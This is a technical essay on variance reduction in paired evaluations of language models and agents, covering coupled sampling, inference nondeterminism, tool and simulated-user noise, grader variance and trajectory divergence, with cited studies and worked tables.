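Coupling doesn't change the expected difference between two models' average scores, but it can change a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. Ties count as a win for neither.

Suppose a question has one good and one bad answer, and A gives the good one with probability p and B with a higher probability q. With separate noise, A wins with probability p(1 − q) and B with probability q(1 − p). With coupled, stable sampling, A never wins and B wins with probability q − p. B's win rate exceeds A's by q − p either way, so coupling cannot change which model ranks higher in this setting.

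Sharing the randomness can change the ranking of three models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common questions. The table shows how often each model gives the good answer and its average win rate against the other two. The column of average success rates is not in their example.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average success | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, coupled |
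|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| M2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| M3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 16.23% | 3.00% |

M3 ranks first and M1 last with separate noise, but M1 ranks first with coupled noise. All three models often fail on question 1, so with separate noise, one model will often succeed by chance when another fails. These chance wins outweigh M1's more dependable advantage on question 2.

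Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may not be genuine. A simpler explanation for this example is that win rates ignore losses. Scoring each model by its win rate minus its loss rate gives the same order (M1, M3, M2) and the same scores (+0.75, 0 and −0.75 percentage points) with either kind of noise.

The right ranking depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

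- Someone choosing a model to rely on should look at average success, which favours M1.
- A website that shows visitors one fresh answer from each of two models, and counts how often each model wins, is measuring the win rate with separate noise. M3 really would win most often there.
- The coupled win rate measures how often switching models improves the answer when the noise stays the same. It can also disagree with average success. A model that always solves one question and never the other has a higher coupled win rate than rivals that solve both questions 55% and 50% of the time, although the first rival succeeds more often overall.

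The coupled win rate also depends on how the software uses the noise. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) objects that reasoning with shared Gumbel noise is possible only with one particular sampling method. That doesn't matter for average scores, because every method gives the same expected difference. It does matter for win rates, even with only two models, once there are more than two grades of answer. Suppose a judge prefers "read" to "edit" and "edit" to "test" in the three-word example:

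| Noise | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 36% | 28% |
| Shared, Gumbel-max | 10% | 1.8% |
| Shared single draw, order "read", "edit", "test" | 10% | 0% |
| Shared single draw, order "read", "test", "edit" | 10% | 10% |

Changing the order of the word list removes A's lead. If the evaluator instead scores the three words 2, 1 and 0, A leads by an average of 0.1 in every row.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared the six Llama models on 500 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, the original 8B model and its 8-bit copy shared first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupled noise, the original ranked first alone, with a win rate of 36.7% to the copy's 35.6%, and the two models tied 24% more often.

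In the Qwen and Mistral tests, coupling put the 8-bit copy ahead of the original, so these results don't show that coupling reveals damage done by compression. The published margins of error, between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, are too small to account for the choice of questions, unless win rates hardly vary between questions. The rankings therefore apply to those 500 questions and may not hold for others.

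### Why a fixed seed may not fix the text

A seed fixes the noise, but the text also depends on the probabilities, which can change slightly each time a server handles the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the main cause is not, as usually thought, that a graphics processor does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

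The main cause is that batch size affects rounding. The order of addition can change a rounded sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The small programs that do a model's arithmetic, called kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Identical batches give identical results, but a user cannot control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are sending requests.

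The researchers asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 began to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new kernels increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement.

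Like batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). This helps explain why OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere promise so little about their seed settings.

Even if a seed made each model give exactly the same answer every time, coupled sampling would also require the two models' samplers to turn that seed into the same noise for the same tokens. An outsider usually can't check whether they do.

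### Deterministic serving and what it costs

Evaluators who run open models themselves can use vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. Both have a mode designed to give repeatable results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang's mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels.

These modes do not always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) changed the batch size, the way the software split up a long prompt, and whether it reused stored calculations from an earlier request. They also compared a model's scores while writing a text with its scores when reading the same text back. The table totals their results, showing how many of 784 comparisons matched exactly. FA3 and Triton are two sets of kernels for the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

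| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, ordinary | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mismatch means at least one score differed in at least one bit, so most of these differences would not change the chosen token. Vosti, the researchers' own program, has a computer-checked proof of repeatability, under stated assumptions about the hardware and supporting software. It runs on a single graphics processor with a fixed configuration. On a workload resembling a conversation with an agent, it was 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

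Repeatability can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that, in one case, adding a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why people mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch so that the model always receives the same shape of input. This keeps the order of the additions the same while still using most of the fast, ordinary kernels.

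An evaluator comparing two different models usually does not need deterministic serving. Rounding changes a token only when two totals are almost exactly tied, and the two models' probabilities normally differ by far more than a rounding error. An occasional changed token makes the pairing slightly less effective but does not favour either model. Deterministic serving is more useful for reproducing a particular run exactly, for example to find out why an agent failed.

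### From short answers to agent runs

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the savings on answers of one letter, one number or one short program, but agents may write many thousands of tokens. If shared noise made two models choose the same next token 99.9% of the time while their texts were identical, they would write the same first 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time. After the first difference, the models continue from different texts, so their next-token probabilities move further apart. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even repeated runs of one agent often diverge within the first few percent of tokens.

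Differences in length cause a second problem, because coupled sampling normally matches noise by the token's position. If A writes "I will open the file" and B writes "I will now open the file", the noise for the third word applies to "open" in one text and "now" in the other. From then on, B's text is one place behind, so the models use different noise for corresponding words and agree no more often than they would with separate noise.

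Evaluators could limit this damage by deriving the noise from a key, as with events in the environment. The key would contain the master seed, the turn, the position within that turn and the token. An extra word in one message would then shift the noise only until the end of that message. The agents' turns can also stop matching, for instance if A runs a test on its fifth turn while B is still reading a file. It is an open question whether keying the noise this way would save a useful number of runs.

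Tests of coupled sampling on agents that take many steps are hard to find. In the nearest one, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied a language model that configures a mobile phone network. The model reads an operator's request, chooses settings, receives measurements from the network and writes a report. The researchers wanted to predict what would have happened if the operator had worded the request differently. They reused the Gumbel noise from the original run, with separate noise for the settings and the report, and estimated the network's random conditions from what happened in that run.

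Each prediction was compared with the true result, a rerun that used the new request and the original random seed. Over 100 cases, the average error in predicted network speed was 0.15 with this method and 0.28 with a fresh, independent run. A GPT-4 judge rated the method's report closer to the true one in 92% of cases.

This shows that shared noise can survive one exchange between a model and its environment. But the same model handled both requests, and the method reused the model's noise and the network's conditions together, so we can't tell from the result how much the shared text sampling contributed. Farzaneh and colleagues did not measure any reduction in the variance of a score difference, and they leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

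Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, tested a multi-step agent, a small model using 13 office tools, but shared only the environment's randomness and left the model's sampling independent. Part of the study's design would help an evaluator decide whether to try coupling the sampling too. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib ran the agent eight times under each of eight sets of environment draws, sampling the model's text separately each time. The variation within a set comes from the model's sampling, including its interaction with the environment. Coupled sampling can reduce only this variation, so if it is small, there is little to gain.

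## Tool outputs that a seed does not control

A seed fixes only the random draws that the evaluator's own software makes. An agent that searches the web or calls a company's service gets answers from systems the evaluator does not control. Its score can also depend on how busy the machine is, what a simulated customer says and how a model grades the work.

Common noise moves both agents' scores by the same amount, so it cancels in the difference. Separate noise affects each run independently and makes the difference more variable. Bias helps one agent on average, and extra runs do not remove it. Each source can produce all three:

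| Source | Common to both runs | Separate for each run | Biased towards one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and search | A site has changed or is down | The same query returns different results | One agent's browsing tool can't open certain sites |
| Third-party services | An outage covers both runs | A random error hits one request | A rate limit stops the agent that makes more requests |
| Timing and time-outs | Both runs fall in the same busy hour | One reply happens to be slow | The limit cuts off the slower agent more often |
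| Shared machines | Both machines are equally busy | Another job slows one machine | One agent needs more memory than the limit allows |
| Simulated users | The customer makes every task easier | The customer words a reply differently | The customer volunteers facts that one agent would not have asked for |
| Model graders | A strict grader marks both down | A second grading gives a different verdict | The grader prefers one agent's style |

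When both agents use the same services, simulated users and graders, most of the remaining noise from these sources probably affects each agent separately. Limits on time and memory are more likely to cause bias.

### How separate noise lowers the correlation

Suppose each agent's score has variance σ² and the paired correlation is ρ. A tool then adds noise with variance τ², separately in each run. The covariance stays at ρσ², but each score's variance rises to σ² + τ², so

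**new ρ = ρσ² / (σ² + τ²).**

For ρ to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, τ² must be 0.6σ². The tool noise then makes up 37.5% of each score's total variance.

| | No tool noise | Separate noise of 0.6σ² | Common noise of 0.6σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each score | σ² | 1.6σ² | 1.6σ² |
| Covariance | 0.8σ² | 0.8σ² | 1.4σ² |
| Paired correlation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Saving factor | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Variance of the difference, per pair | 0.4σ² | 1.6σ² | 0.4σ² |

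Noise that is separate for each agent quadruples the number of pairs the evaluator needs. Noise common to both agents leaves that number unchanged and raises the saving factor only because the independent design then needs a larger sample.

The calculation is different for pass-or-fail scores, whose variance is always p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, with a correlation of 0.8 between their results. If random faults hit 23% of each agent's runs, independently for each agent, and every affected run fails, the correlation falls to 0.5.

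Faults can be that common. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts in their Terminal-Bench data because of crashed sandboxes, interrupted model services and similar problems. Counting that many runs as failures would lower the correlation in the example to 0.46. Excluding them avoids this drop, but an evaluator should rerun both runs in an affected pair and check whether one agent causes more of the faults.

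### Search results and web pages

*DR Tulu* (2025), a project to train a research agent, measured search noise by repeating 100 Google queries. When a query was repeated almost immediately, the two top-ten lists shared 7.67 results on average, 5.64 of them at the same rank. After a week, the lists shared 6.01 results, 2.93 of them at the same rank. Running both agents at the same time instead of a week apart would therefore remove only about 40% of the mismatch between the lists.

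Different search results don't always change the score. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) points out that two runs may need different numbers of searches and both find the answer. *TaxoBench* (2026) reran twelve models three times on organising fixed material, and on one measure no model's standard deviation exceeded 0.43 points. Scores varied more when agents had to find the material themselves, although the longer task also gave the models' own sampling more chances to affect the scores.

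Matching seeds cannot remove variation in the results a search tool returns. *QRAE* (2026) compares two search agents over five paired seeds, but its online search service can return different results in each run.

Website changes mostly affect both agents alike. In *WebFovea* (2026), a test on 100 live-website tasks, 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition, and the researchers could not reach the sites for 16 tasks. If no task had both problems and the agents tied on those 29, a ten-point lead on the other 71 would appear as 7.1 points overall. But an outdated reference answer could favour an agent that relies on its memory instead of reading the page.

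Browsing tools can favour one agent too. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI companies' own page-fetching services on 90 public pages that change often. Anthropic's service gave outdated content for 20 pages and returned no copy of 21% of the 90, mostly because it refuses to open certain sites. As with scaffolds, a comparison of two models therefore needs to give both the same browsing tool.

### Time limits and busy machines

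The six-point gap in Anthropic's infrastructure study came from running one Claude model under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. Tripling the resources did not significantly change the success rate, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, so most of that gain came from approaches that tighter limits rule out.

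Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and stopping the task only if it exceeds a higher limit. The two amounts should, in its view, be chosen so that scores at either one agree within noise. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations match.

Resource limits can affect one model much more than another. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) ran models five times on Terminal-Bench 2 with the usual time and memory limits, and five times without them. Removing the limits raised GPT-5.2's score by 11.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.7. GPT-5.2 trailed GPT-5.2-codex by 6.1 points with the limits and led by 0.9 without them. Chance could explain this seven-point swing, because treating the four scores as independent gives it a 95% interval of about −2 to 16 points, though a task-by-task analysis might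 narrow that interval.

The same study identifies two causes of delay outside an agent's control. Slow or failed replies from the model's servers use up the agent's time limit, and tasks running on the same machine compete for network capacity, which slows their downloads. The two agents should therefore run on separate machines of the same type. If A's downloads slow B down, A's good runs tend to coincide with B's bad runs, which makes the covariance negative.

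A long time limit removes most of this problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

The scoring rule for time-outs also affects results. Buchanan and colleagues graded the work an agent had done when its time ran out, and 11.8% of those attempts passed. Counting every time-out as a failure would have lowered the scores of the agents that timed out most.

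### Simulated customers

In customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench and its successors, a second language model usually plays the customer. The agent books flights, returns purchases or solves similar problems while following company rules. Three studies kept the agent fixed and changed only the customer: Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*; Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*; and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*.

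| Study | Agent | Customers | Tasks | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 models | 115 retail | 67.0% to 75.9% |
| Jain and Sandhu | GPT-5.5 | 7 models | 375 in four domains | 64.4% to 79.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 31 models and 451 people | 165 airline and retail | 63.6% with people, up to 77.8% with models |

Chance accounts for part of the nine-point range in Seshadri and colleagues' results, since repeated tests with one customer model had standard deviations of up to 3.5 points. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per customer model, but their 15-point range is too large to be mainly chance.

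Simulated customers often make the agent's work too easy. Zhou and colleagues found that they are more polite than people, give more information at once and object less when the agent makes mistakes. Jain and Sandhu found that the most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This fault hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations. A paired test with such a customer could hide the advantage of an agent that asks better questions.

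Much of the effect of changing the customer seems to be common to all agents. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four agents in three domains, with three models as the customer. One agent's retail score was 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. But every agent scored highest with Sonnet 5 in every domain, and the four agents ranked in the same order in telecoms with all three customers. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) likewise found that four assistants ranked in the same order with three user models, and found no sign that a user model favoured an assistant built on the same model.

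Bias is still possible and can be hard to detect. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested simulators altered to favour particular agents. Those agents' scores and ranks changed substantially, but the results of automatic checks on the conversations barely changed. A better check is to repeat the paired test with several customer models and see whether the lead changes.

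### Model graders

An evaluator can measure a grader's noise by having it grade the same saved runs again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this three times and found standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4's success rate and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6's. Rerunning the agents from the start gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70. A complete rerun includes grading, so regrading alone cannot truly be noisier. Kimi's higher figure for regrading is mainly due to the imprecision of estimates from three repeats, though the two tests also used different agent settings.

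*ModalSearcher* (2026) repeated both the runs and the grading five times and found that results usually varied less across regradings than across reruns. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had each grading model assess 100 saved runs three times at temperature zero. The standard deviations ranged from 0 to 4 points, depending on the grading model.

Grader noise can be reduced without running the agent again. Averaging K independent verdicts on each saved run divides this part of the variance by K. If the evaluator uses several graders, the same ones should assess both runs in a pair, so that a strict grader affects both scores. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows that assigning graders at random turns their differences in strictness into extra noise, and proposes rotating them so that each grades equally often.

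A fixed rule has no sampling noise but can still be wrong. When people in Zhou and colleagues' study judged conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures, they considered 70.6% of them successful.

### Sharing tool replies within a pair

When both agents can use live tools at the same time, a shared cache (a store of earlier replies) turns much of the separate noise into common noise:

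1. Start an empty cache for each pair of runs.
2. Convert each request to a standard form, for example by removing session codes.
3. If the cache already holds a reply to that request, return it after the same delay as the original reply.
4. Otherwise, send the request to the live tool and save its reply, its delay and any error.
5. Start again with an empty cache for the next pair, so that lucky and unlucky replies average out.

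Both agents get answers to all their requests, because new requests go to the live tool. Requests that only one agent makes still add noise that the two agents don't share. Without step 3's delay, whichever agent asked second would get faster replies and have more time to work.

*ArcticSwarm* (2026) uses a similar cache for agents that work together on one question. The cache stores failed page requests as well as successful ones. Storing failures would also make sense in a paired test, because both agents should get the same error when they request the same page.

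Sharing cached tool outputs between agents suits tools that only read information. If agent A books the last seat on a flight, agent B must not receive A's confirmation from the cache. Each agent needs its own copy of any service it can change.

The standard form also needs testing. *Weblica* (2026), which records websites for training agents, found that otherwise identical requests failed to match because their timestamps and session codes differed. But removing too much from a request could give two different searches the same reply.

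### Recordings and mock services

An evaluator who cannot use live tools during the test can record their replies beforehand. The simplest method is to replay them in their original order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) explains that this fails because an agent that reads two records in the opposite order receives the wrong record each time. The paper proposes a mock service, a program that stands in for the real one and uses the request and the session's current state to find each reply.

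If agent B is tested on tool outputs recorded from agent A's run, the recording contains every reply A needed but may lack some that B needs. Suppose both agents would succeed 60% of the time with live tools, and a tenth of B's successes depend on pages that A never opened. With the recording, B scores 54%, so A appears to lead by six percentage points. Running more pairs does not remove this error.

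Selecting which recordings to keep can make this worse. *Weblica* keeps only sessions in which the recorded agent succeeded using the stored pages. This is reasonable for training data, but a comparison based on those sessions would favour the recorded agent.

Filling gaps in the stored replies with invented ones creates another risk, because if B makes more unusual requests than A, B gets more invented information. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning test, a request that differs slightly from stored ones, for example in its search radius, may have no stored reply. A language model then writes one, using the eight most similar stored replies as examples. The benchmark logs these cases and keeps invented replies out of the main store.

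An evaluator can reduce these biases by combining recordings from both agents and several others, then reporting how many of each agent's requests went unanswered. If one agent has many more unanswered requests, the evaluator should add the missing replies to the recording and run both agents again. Recordings from several days are also necessary, because one recording, like one seed, captures a single set of lucky and unlucky replies.

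A mock service that calculates its replies from a database has no such gaps, but it takes longer to build and may reject a valid request that its programmer did not expect.

### Frozen snapshots

A snapshot is a saved copy of the files, websites or databases that an agent will use. The evaluator makes it before the first run, restores it before each later run and blocks access to the live version. This keeps the content from changing between runs. It also avoids anti-robot checks, which *TimeWarp* (2026) cites as a reason not to test on live websites.

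Identical snapshots can still favour one agent. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that the public copies of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software problems, still contained later changes to the programs, including the correct fixes. Some models found these while examining the project's history. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 3.5 points on the original copies, but trailed by about 4 after the researchers removed the later changes.

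As a snapshot gets older, the agent that performs best on it may no longer perform best on current websites. A newer model may also have been trained on the answers. An evaluator can use snapshots for precision and repeat a smaller test on the live web to check whether the same agent still leads.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) saves only the web pages that an agent's answer cites, so that the grader sees roughly what the agent saw. This prevents later changes to those pages from affecting the verdict, but search results can still vary between runs.

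### Matching simulated users

Before a conversation begins, the evaluator can fix what the simulated customer wants, knows and will accept. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, gives each simulated caller a decision tree that settles such choices in advance. The evaluator can then locally run the model that plays the customer and key its sampling noise to the task, repetition and turn, as with other random events. Both agents get the same replies until their messages differ. After that, the replies may differ too, and part of that difference is a real effect of the agents' behaviour.

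Keyed seeds cannot correct a customer model that is too helpful. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore check each conversation and regenerate it if the customer model strays from its instructions, which happened in 12.0% of trials across four systems. If one agent's confusing answers cause more of these errors, regenerating the conversations would hide some of that agent's failures and could bias the comparison. The evaluator should report how often each agent's conversations were regenerated.

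### Running both agents at the same time

Running both agents at the same time makes outages, busy periods and website changes more likely to affect both. The evaluator should use the same machine type for both, swap which agent gets which machine, and spread the pairs over several days. Simultaneous runs cannot remove random differences between individual replies, as the immediately repeated Google searches showed.

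The test environments must match even in details that seem irrelevant. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test in which several of four models chose different programming tools on Windows than on Linux. In another test, the testers wanted to see whether agents would choose Microsoft's Azure cloud service without prompting. The test account was called "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path, and the testers could not tell whether this had influenced the choice. Microsoft recommends using neutral names, fixing software versions and recording the whole environment with each result.

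The two runs also need separate data. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) shows how a delayed change from one run can reach a shared service after another run has started. Giving each agent its own copy of the service prevents this. If that is impossible, the evaluator should run the agents one after the other, and between runs wait for all changes to finish and then reset the service.

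## When the two runs take different paths

Suppose two coding agents receive the same bug report, the same files and the same random draws. Agent A opens the settings file, and agent B runs the tests. A sees forty lines of settings, while B sees an error message that names a different file. Each agent bases its second action on what it has just seen, so their second actions will probably differ. A few steps later they are working on different versions of the program.

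The divergence point is the first step or token at which two trajectories differ. After it, a shared random draw may no longer affect matching events in the two runs. For example, a draw that decides whether a download fails affects only an agent that downloads something. Glasserman and Yao's guarantee can fail even when the runs differ only in the order of events, and here some events happen in only one run.

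### How early repeated runs split

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified to measure how much results vary between runs by chance alone. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 problems. A trajectory averaged about 31 tool calls. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was smallest for Qwen3-32B with nano-agent at its recommended temperature (2.2 points) and largest for Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature zero (6 points, from 60.6% to 66.6%).

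| Model and scaffold | Mean solved, temperature 0 | Standard deviation, temperature 0 | Standard deviation, recommended temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 22.3% | 1.8 points | 1.4 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 20.4% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 19.2% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.8% | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
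| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 35.4% | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

According to the paper's abstract, standard deviations exceed 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is true of three of the six agents. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation in any row. It may not have increased the variation either. The pooled standard deviations are 1.5 points at temperature zero and 1.2 at the recommended settings, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

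The runs split almost immediately. With nano-agent, the median divergence point for DeepSWE-preview was token 5 at its recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 and token 32, respectively. The abstract places the split within the first few percent of tokens, and the conclusion places it within the first 1%. Both figures probably overstate how far into a run the split occurs. The paper equates token 5 with 0.5% of a trajectory, which implies a trajectory of 1,000 tokens, but a run with 31 tool calls is surely much longer.

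In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework. One run then wrote "Let me search", looked inside a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The other wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory and succeeded. The researchers picked this case as an illustration and did not measure how often an early split changes the outcome.

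All these figures come from repeats of one agent, so they do not measure ρ between two agents. They show how quickly luck separates two runs when the model, the prompt and the tools are identical. With two different agents, differences in how they behave also separate the runs.

### How run length lowers the correlation

A simple model shows what early splits do to a paired test. Suppose a score is the sum of contributions from T steps, and luck gives each contribution the same variance s². While the runs match, luck affects both agents equally, so a step adds s² to the covariance. After they split, a step adds nothing. If the runs stay matched from one step to the next with probability q, they still match at step t with probability qᵗ. The covariance is then s²(q + q² + … + qᵀ), and each agent's variance is Ts². Dividing one by the other gives

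**ρ = (1/T) Σ qᵗ, summed from t = 1 to T.**

In this model, ρ is the average share of a run that stays matched. The table gives ρ, with the saving factor in brackets.

| Steps | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 (1.1) | 0.59 (2.4) | 0.95 (19) |
| 30 | 0.03 (1.0) | 0.29 (1.4) | 0.86 (7.1) |
| 100 | 0.01 (1.0) | 0.09 (1.1) | 0.63 (2.7) |

With q = 0.9, the runs match on average for about six steps out of ten, or about nine out of a hundred. Making the run ten times longer adds only three matched steps, so the matched share falls from 59% to 9%. Raising q to 0.99 would bring the longer run's matched share up to about 63%, but the two agents would have to make the same choice 99 times out of 100.

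The assumption of equal variance affects ρ. At q = 0.9, ρ would be 0.31 if the first ten of 100 steps carried half the variance, and 0.05 if the last ten did. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, argues that an early wrong action commits an agent to a bad path, which suggests the first case is more realistic. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, instead give more weight to late deviations, because they expect an agent to explore at first but to know what it is doing by the end. Their weighting is a choice about how to measure consistency, not evidence that late steps carry more variance.

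Runs that split sometimes come back together, which the model also leaves out. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. Their first two steps differ, but both end with the same confirmed trip. If split runs had a 5% chance of rejoining at each step, ρ for 100 steps at q = 0.9 would rise from 0.09 to 0.37. An evaluator gets this benefit only by keying the random draws to events rather than step numbers.

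### What keeps the correlation up

Some luck reaches both agents whatever they do. A supplier raises its prices on Tuesday, or a website goes down for an hour. If such events account for a fraction f of the variance and affect both agents equally, then

**ρ = f + (1 − f)(1/T) Σ qᵗ.**

With f = 0.3 and q = 0.9, ρ is 0.71 for 10 steps and 0.36 for 100, so the saving factor falls from 3.5 to 1.6 instead of from 2.4 to 1.1. It cannot fall below 1/(1 − f), which is 1.43 here. This effect may explain the high estimated correlation over 2,000 steps in the ERRAND experiment, which used a scripted schedule of changes. Paired outcomes also stayed correlated in Sharma's simulated economy, although the two versions learned different policies.

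The fraction f can be large. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) tested agents that had been trained by reinforcement learning and then left unchanged. It started several continuations from the same state, with separate environment draws in one test and shared draws in another. Most of the variation between continuations came from randomness in the environment rather than the agent's choice of action. A coding agent in a sealed container is exposed to far fewer outside events, so its f is probably close to zero.

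Task difficulty also continues to affect both runs after they diverge, because a hard task stays hard on every path. Suppose difficulty accounts for half of each agent's variance, roughly the share estimated earlier for SWE-Bench-Verified, and affects both agents alike. Sharing only the tasks then gives a saving factor of 2. Sharing the draws as well, with q = 0.9, raises the factor to 4.8 for a 10-step run but only to 2.2 for a 100-step run, so nearly all the saving in long runs comes from sharing the tasks.

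### How soon two different models split

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured how long two models agree when they continue from the same point. A Qwen model with either 4 billion or 14 billion parameters worked on problems from SWE-bench Verified at temperature zero. After each run finished, Gonuguntla went back to the points 30% and 70% of the way through it, rebuilt the environment at each point in a fresh container, and tested two continuations, one by the same model and one by the other. Both started with the same files and conversation history.

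| Model before and after the fork | First action differs, fork at 30% | Steps matched, fork at 30% | Steps matched, fork at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, then 4B again | 35% | 27% | 63% |
| 4B, then 14B | 74% | 3% | 34% |
| 14B, then 14B again | 6% | 74% | 86% |
| 14B, then 4B | 77% | 8% | 39% |

"Steps matched" is the average share of the original run's remaining actions that come before the first difference. If the simple model held, this share would equal ρ for the luck within a task, so the early switches imply a saving factor of 1.03 to 1.09. The two models agreed on the first action only about a quarter of the time, so q = 0.9 looks too high for a pair like this.

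These shares may somewhat understate how often two runs would share environment draws, because Gonuguntla counted two commands as different unless every character matched. Two ways of searching the same folder might well meet the same events. But the shares may be too high for agents that start from nothing, because the second model could see the first model's work and may have imitated its style.

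In the two same-model rows, the 4B model departed from its own earlier run on more than 90% of forks, and the 14B model did so on about half. The servers stored the two models' weights in different compressed formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the difference to serving conditions, not to the number of parameters.

### Where runs split

Runs often diverge in how the agent plans to find information. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a deployed agent 739 questions about product documentation, ten times each. For every pair of runs that gave different answers, they looked for the first step at which the agent acted differently.

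| First difference between the runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Searches: number, type or content | 43.9% |
| Final answer only, after the same searches | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Within the top row, the most common cause was a difference in how many searches the agent launched at once in its first round, which accounted for 20.1% of all the pairs. In a paired test, if one run launches four searches and the other launches three, the fourth has no counterpart, and it can shift later draws just as the supplier's quote did in the simulated shop. The exact percentages depend on how similar two queries had to be to count as the same, and Gupta and colleagues did not try other thresholds.

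How early two runs split depends heavily on the model. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. The agents had only three tools, yet they averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. Two runs of Llama 3.1 70B chose the same action 38% of the time at step 1, 27% at step 2 and 13% at step 3. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure at step 2 was 74%. Questions that needed more steps tended to produce more distinct sequences, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across the four models.

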